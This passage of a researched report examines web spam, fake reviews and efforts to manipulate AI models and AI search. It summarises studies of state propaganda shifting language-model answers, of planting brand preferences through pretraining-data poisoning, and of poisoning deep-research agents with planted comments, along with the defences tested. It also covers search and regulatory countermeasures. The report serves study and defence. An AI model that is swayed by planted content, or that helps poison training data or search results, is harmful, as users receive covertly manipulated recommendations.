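State media provide stronger evidence that large amounts of one-sided text affect models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset based on Common Crawl. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material.

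Commercial models also seem to have been trained on such text. When the researchers gave them the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly.

The researchers then gave a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on Chinese documents. After it trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Ordinary Chinese web pages also had a weaker effect, so some of the change came from training on Chinese text in general.

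This model's main training included little Chinese, and the 6,400 articles were concentrated in extra pretraining afterward. They would probably have much less effect if they were scattered among billions of others. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which also used extra pretraining, found that false facts changed a model's answers even when the questions took a different form, though the effects were weaker in other languages.

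Commercial models show a similar pattern. On the study's website, Waight and colleagues report that people who compared answers about China's leaders and institutions rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of propaganda, because censorship removes criticism and independent writers in different languages may also hold different views.

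The researchers believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote for its citizens, and developers collected the text because it was plentiful and free. The government also had years to spread its version and the power to suppress others, whereas the maker of a garden hose can fill the web with praise but can't delete its rivals' reviews.

### Could sellers plant a brand preference?

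In principle, astroturfing could work in the same way. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models recall names roughly in proportion to how often the names appear in training text. Retrieval instead depends on a search engine's ranking, so a brand that models recall often from training could still rank poorly in search, or the reverse.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely planted comments are to reach training data. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of Common Crawl pages. In a simulation that posted nothing on real sites, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of the pages then passed filters like Olmo 3's:

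0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

The 0.13% estimate is the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. To get comments into 0.13% of all pages, a spammer would have to post on every page that has comments, or about 93 million pages in an average crawl. The estimate may be too high, because many sites have protections against automated posting that the simulation could not detect. Text in advertisements never reached the extracted pages.

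The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's preferences. They trained small models on data that included short passages favouring one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two new answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often the model preferred the promoted company. The token counts follow from the size of each model's training set.

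| Model's parameters | Planted tokens | Share of training text | After pretraining | After chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 2.8 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The two smaller doses had similar effects after pretraining, although the planted text's share of the larger model's data was a tenth of its share of the smaller model's. The same is true of the two doses of nearly three million tokens. So the amount of planted text may matter more than its share for brand preferences too. But the experiment covered only three pairs of companies and repeated the same few passages many times, unlike a varied campaign.

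Chatbot training removed most of the effect in the larger models. But Zhang and colleagues had found that planted preferences persisted through such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether the training removes them. Both studies made models choose between two named companies. Getting a model to suggest an unknown brand unprompted is probably harder.

Parikh's findings suggest that planted preferences might fade during preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. Across 102 models, the brand named most often differed from the one recommended most often in 26 of 42 product categories. For running shoes, the models named Nike most often but recommended Brooks. In three open models, much of this shift came from preference training, which raised the recommended brand's share by 11 to 24 points, although the training examples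 hardly mentioned brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one model, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times.

The brands a model might recommend still come from pretraining. One raw model continued a sentence recommending a good web browser with "Firefox" in 13 of 20 attempts, but continued a sentence about a well-known browser with "Chrome" in 10 of 20. Fake reviews might therefore help a brand more than plain mentions, because they put its name in advice. Parikh did not test this, and the brands in the study were already famous. The brand would also have to fit the general preferences a model learns in preference training, which are hard to influence from outside.

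A learned preference may have little effect once a shopper asks about specific products. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that models overwhelmingly chose well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that any difference in quality removed this advantage. If an AI search service retrieves a credible test in which the Verdano hose burst, a weak preference learned from praise for the hose is unlikely to decide the answer.

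None of these studies follows a real marketing campaign from the web into a commercial model. Tang and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of paid placements, but they tested AI search, so their results don't show whether any model would mention the clients without searching the web. A seller who wants to get a product into a model's training data has to wait for crawlers, filters and the release of a new model, without knowing whether the pages were kept. By contrast, an AI service repeated the Apollo-9 wristband's invented features within two hours.

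## What have search engines, platforms and regulators done, and has it worked?

In March 2024, Google added three practices to its definition of search spam, and the owner of the hose page could be using any of them. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) lists scaled content abuse, such as publishing the same hose article for 200 towns; expired domain abuse, such as reusing the gardening club's old address; and site reputation abuse, such as renting the newspaper's "Reviews" section. Google gave sites until May 5 to deal with site reputation abuse.

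All three rules apply to pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings. The rules still allow someone to buy an old domain for a new site that serves readers, or a newspaper to carry advertising meant for its regular audience. Google can lower the ranking of sites that break the rules or remove them from the results, either through an automated system called SpamBrain or through a penalty imposed by an employee, which it calls a manual action.

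Rijo explains that Google also bars its advertisements from pages that break its search spam policies. A page that cost one cent to write can survive losing a third of its visitors, but not all its income. AI-written sites rely more on Google's AdSense than other sites do, according to He and Govindan, so this penalty could hurt them more than a lower rank would. However, an owner can switch to affiliate links or another advertising network.

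In May 2026, Google stated that its spam policies also cover the AI-written answers in its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this added no new rules. The policies don't cover other companies' AI answers. If the maker of the Verdano hose plants pages to influence ChatGPT, Google can demote them in Google Search, but OpenAI has to deal with them in ChatGPT.

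### Why Google does not ban AI-written text

Google's older rule depended on how a page was written. As late as April 2022, its search advocate John Mueller said that machine-written text broke the guidelines. In February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT came out, Google said that using AI was acceptable unless the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. The 2024 rule covers mass-produced pages whether people or programs wrote them, so it would also apply to a content farm that uses low-paid freelancers.

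A ban on AI text would be hard to enforce, because detectors miss much text from new models and wrongly flag some human writing. It would also remove useful pages from the results, such as a plumber's real advice about frozen pipes that a chatbot had tidied up, while leaving in a human-written review of ten hoses the reviewer never tested.

But purpose is hard to observe. Rijo notes that Google has never published a number of pages, or a rate of publishing, that counts as abuse. Google also can't easily judge a page's value from its text. It explains in *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* that a poor page may contain all the right words, so it looks for the tactics that spammers use. It keeps its detection methods secret to avoid helping spammers.

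In October 2026, Google added advice that site owners should check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, but it can't see whether they do. A site owner who tested ten hoses may publish a page very similar to one by an owner who only claims to have tested them. A rule about the value of a page therefore works only as well as the signals used to tell such pages apart.

### A 45% reduction that outsiders cannot check

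Google expected the March 2024 changes, together with its work since 2022, to reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40%. In April it raised the figure to 45%, according to Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). The announcement doesn't define low quality precisely, describe the sample of searches or give the share of bad results before and after the changes.

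A 45% cut means little to searchers without the starting share of bad results. If ten results in every hundred were bad before, 5.5 would remain, but a drop from two to 1.1 is one few people would notice. The figure also combines two years of work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 2024 rules.

An outside check would need search results saved before the changes, a public definition of low quality, and raters who did not know the date of each result. Bevendorff and colleagues saved results for 7,392 product searches until September 2023, so someone could repeat those searches and at least compare the amount of affiliate spam. This comparison would cover only product reviews, and it could not separate the effect of the 2024 rules from everything else that has happened since.

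People in the search trade were sceptical from the start. In a poll on X, about 80% of 1,385 voters doubted that Google would achieve the expected 40% reduction in low-quality search results (Search Engine Roundtable's *~80% Feel Google's March Core & Spam Updates Won't Reduce Low-Quality Search Results* (2024)). They voted two days after the announcement, before the changes had fully taken effect, so the poll measured trust in Google rather than the quality of its results.

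Google also says it filters out 40 billion spam pages a day. The figure shows that spammers produce an enormous amount, but searchers are affected by the pages that get through, and those could increase even as Google blocks more.

### The spam updates of 2026

Google runs SpamBrain all the time and announces larger improvements to its spam systems as "spam updates". It released four in 2026. The first began on March 24 and finished in under a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). The next two began on June 24 and August 18 and took two to three days each. The fourth ran from September to October, according to Schwartz's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

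The updates have also come closer together. The August 2025 and March 2026 updates started about 210 days apart, and the next two gaps were 92 and 55 days. Rijo puts the latest cycle at 37 days.

Frequent updates could make spam less profitable even if they catch no larger share of it. Suppose the thousand one-cent pages from the earlier example, which cost $10 and earn $25, earn that money evenly over 250 days, or 10 cents a day. If the owner launches them at a random time and the next update removes them, they last on average half the time between updates. With updates 210 days apart, they last 105 days and earn $10.50, just enough to cover their cost. With updates every 37 days, they earn $1.85. But each update misses some sites, and the owner can put the same pages on another domain.

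*Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) relays an attendee's notes from an event in Barcelona where Google staff explained the faster pace of updates. According to the notes, Google issues more updates because there is so much more new content, and it now uses AI to help catch spam. Gary Illyes, a Google analyst, warned that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam. The notes don't include figures for how much spam the AI tools find or how often they are wrong. Using AI to find spam is also different from detecting AI-written text, since a program could look for 32 sites with identical code without determining whether AI wrote their articles.

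In November, Google followed with a core update, which reassesses the overall quality of pages instead of enforcing the spam rules. The rollout took 14 days and finished on November 24 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*). *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares the update to the 2011 change that hurt Demand Media, and advises site owners to check which groups of templated pages lost visibility. This is one practitioner's reading, published nine days after the update ended. Affiliate spam regained ground between the updates of 2022 and 2023, so it is too early to say whether the effect Taylor describes will last.

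### Companies that rank themselves first

A company can publish its own list of the best products and put itself at the top. Google now seems to cite fewer of these lists in its AI Overviews. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Lily Ray, the SEO practitioner who warned about "SEO parasites" in 2024, found a 38% drop in these citations.

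The decline alone does not show that Google got better at recognising self-promotion, because companies may have retitled or removed their lists. The Chinese bicycle brand, for example, replaced its rankings with other formats.

Ray also looked at 100 searches for business software. Among the AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking page, 83% did not recommend that company. The tactic may have backfired for these companies, since their pages could have supplied the names of rivals. The other 17% did recommend the company, but the figures don't show how many would have done so without the page. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without such pages.

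Ray advises companies that Google has penalised, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The results cover only one kind of product on one search engine. If Google does give less weight to lists on a company's own site, the company can pay another site to publish the list, which makes the connection harder to see.

### Honest sites demoted by mistake

Any filter strict enough to remove much spam will also demote some honest sites. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sites are spam, and a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It demotes 900 spam sites and 90 honest ones, so one in eleven demoted sites is honest. Google doesn't publish its error rates, and outsiders can't calculate them without knowing which sites it demoted and why.

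After a manual action, Google notifies the site's owner, who can fix the problem and ask for a new review. Google sends no notice of an automated demotion. The owner sees only a fall in visits, which could also be due to a core update, a better competitor or an AI answer above the results. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that a site can recover from a spam update, but that improvement may appear only after Google's systems have detected months of compliance with its rules.

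An honest site may not survive that long. The site in the earlier example spends $1,000 on testing ten hoses and earns $1,500 from 30,000 visits. If those visits are spread evenly over a year and the site loses 90% of its traffic for six months, it gets 16,500 visits, earns $825 and loses $175. A content farm can spread its risk over 18 domains and replace any that Google demotes, but the tester has only one domain, with a reputation that took years to build.

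Secrecy makes this worse, since an owner who doesn't know which signal caused the demotion can't tell what to change. Publishing the signals would help that owner, but also spammers. Giving every demoted site a confidential explanation and a human review would avoid some of the harm, but it would be expensive for Google, and spammers would file appeals too.

### Planted comments on other people's pages

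Demoting a site does not punish someone who plants a comment on Reddit, because that person has no site to demote. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell experiment, shows why planted comments are also a hard problem for AI search. It tested three open research agents, programs that run many searches and write a long report from the results. The test used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments.

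Different questions on the same topic often led an agent to the same few pages, many of them open to anyone's comments or edits. The researchers added short recommendations for invented products and businesses to the search results on their own system. When they altered one such page per topic, the agents mentioned the invented name in 22% to 37% of their reports. This hardly ever worked for two dietary supplement topics, where searches seldom returned the same pages. The researchers could not test commercial agents this way without posting false claims on the real web.

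They then tried three defences. The simplest was to block eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit. This keeps out comments planted on those sites, but also real owners' accounts of using a product. The researchers state in their summary that blocking degrades the reports, but the average score for one agent fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They note that their scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand accounts.

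Filters that look for odd text did not work reliably. The planted comments were slightly more fluent than real ones, so a filter for clumsy writing would have removed more genuine comments than planted ones. Given one planted and one real comment, a filter that flagged the more fluent one as planted would have been right only about two thirds of the time. The researchers also considered having a language model screen every comment from these sites, which would increase the agents' use of language models by 7% to 11%. They did not measure how many planted comments this would catch.

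The third defence looked for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Manipulated reports resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on different questions resembled each other. Reports on the same question naturally have more in common, so a better baseline would have been the similarity between two clean reports on one question. Still, a single added recommendation leaves most of a report unchanged, so a check of its general style is unlikely to find it.

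Moderators might remove planted comments before a search engine indexes them. Zhang and colleagues did not test how long such comments stay up, so the rates they report apply only to comments that are not removed. Moderators of supplement forums tightened their rules after an early version of the paper appeared, and said people were already trying to plant comments there.

### What the law can reach

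In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews has applied since October 2024. It forbids companies to write, buy or sell reviews attributed to people who do not exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also forbids companies to present review sites they control as independent. The rule allows fines of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025, the agency warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule.

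This ban clearly covers the thirty people whom the hose maker pays to pose as customers on gardening forums. It is less clear whether it covers the hose page, which ranks products without testing them but doesn't invent a customer. A false "we tested" may still be deceptive under other law. To enforce the rule, the regulator has to find out who ordered the posts, but a brand may have hired a contractor that hired someone else, and some of them may be abroad.

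European regulators have spent more effort on limiting Google's enforcement than on the spam itself. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Google's site reputation policy unfairly demoted news publishers that host material from commercial partners. Such partnerships are a common source of income for newspapers, and publishers complained that Google could remove an entire section from its results almost overnight. If the Commission found a breach of the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, it could fine Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

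Google partly gave way. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from August 30, manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results for searchers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). There, Google may instead treat the rented section as separate from the newspaper and let it gradually earn its own rank. The hose page would then compete with other hose pages without the newspaper's reputation, which was the policy's aim. But Google says that this separation is not automatic and that the section does not lose the newspaper's advantage immediately.

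The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applies it, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. This is not a formal decision to close the case. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* notes that publishers remain exposed to Google's automated ranking systems. The think tank ITIF criticised the change as a cost of the European law in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026).

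The split gives researchers a rare chance to measure a penalty's effect. If Google penalises a rented section, the penalty affects search results in Toronto but not in Paris. Researchers could run the same searches from both cities and compare the results with those saved before August 30, to allow for ordinary regional differences.

China has acted more directly against manipulation of AI answers. Its advertising law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and a 2024 guide applies this to unlabelled promotion online. After the Apollo-9 broadcast, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. A September 2026 bulletin named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

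The campaign has not stopped the network that Tang and colleagues studied, which was still publishing in October. The bicycle brand's switch away from rankings came in the same month as the bulletin, but the researchers can't say whether the accounts were avoiding regulators or offering clients something new. They note that officials have so far targeted individual firms and articles, while nearly 200 accounts can promote a single client.

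### Judging accounts instead of articles

Platforms have information that an article's text does not reveal, such as when an account was created, what else it has promoted and which other accounts post at the same time. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms screen accounts for these patterns. The platform funds this work or, as on Reddit, relies on volunteers to do it.

Removing a few accounts could have a large effect, because 116 of the 1,985 accounts (5.8%) published 27.5% of the paid placements. But operators can evidently get new accounts easily. The number of active accounts in the main Bilibili group rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while the average number of placements per account rose only from 54 to 62. More than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had published no placements in the last 60 days of the study, so a platform that takes months to ban an account may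 be banning one that its operator has already abandoned.

Acting faster would cause more mistakes, because a new account has little history. Even the researchers' rule wrongly accepted most of the ordinary accounts in their test. Spammers could also give each account fewer clients and spread its posts over more days, which would raise their costs and slow them down.

AI search services could use the same evidence without banning anyone. If a service recognised that five pages came from one coordinated group, it could count them as a single source. Matching titles would catch only some of these pages, since just 14% of the placements the researchers compared had a nearly identical title on another account. The service would also need account histories, which the platforms hold. Baidu runs both the Wenxin assistant and the Baijiahao platform, so it already has the histories for Baijiahao accounts.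 Checks on Baijiahao would probably help most, because AI services cited 13 of the 62 accounts there that promoted the clients in the test questions, compared with only 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

### Proof that a person wrote it

Another proposal is to have people prove they are human before they post. A platform could check an identity document, or accept a digital credential that each person can obtain only once. This would address one person running ten accounts, but it would not stop the hose maker from paying thirty real people to post. It also can't show whether a verified person typed a comment or pasted it from a chatbot.

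Much of the burden of identity checks would fall on readers and honest posters, who would have to give up some privacy, and people without the right documents might be shut out. Someone asking about an illness may not want to verify their identity, even if other users never see it. Spammers would rent verified accounts, raising the price of a fake comment from almost nothing to whatever a real person charges. That would hurt a scheme with thousands of accounts more than one with thirty.

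AI text can be marked, for example with a watermark, but this identifies only text from models whose developers add the mark. A spammer can use another model or have one reword the text, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote it. Even a perfect watermark wouldn't show whether a page's advice is any good.

### Paid, curated and open search

A search engine funded by subscriptions, such as Kagi, has less reason to tolerate pages full of advertising, because it loses income when users leave. People who can't or won't pay don't benefit. The engine still has to infer quality from signals, and part of its advantage may come from being small, since few spammers study an engine with few users.

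Human curators can make checks that a ranking program can't, such as asking a reviewer for test results. This is expensive, and it works better for a few hundred sites about garden tools than for every question people ask. An approved list also makes each site on it more valuable to spammers, who may buy the site or rent a section of it, so curators would have to keep checking the sites they have approved.

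An open web index is a public database of pages on which anyone can build a search engine. Researchers could use it to test ranking methods and publish their error rates, which nobody can do with Google's index, but it doesn't detect spam by itself. Taxpayers, donors or the engines that use it would have to pay for crawling and storage. Spammers could also see exactly what the index contains, but they would have to satisfy several ranking formulas instead of one.

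Rival engines also lack Google's record of what people search for and click on. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision on how Google must share anonymised search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search (European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Google must begin sharing in January 2027, according to Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026). The data could help smaller engines recognise pages that satisfy searchers. But if they all learn from the clicks of Google's users, a spammer who fakes those clicks could mislead several engines at once.
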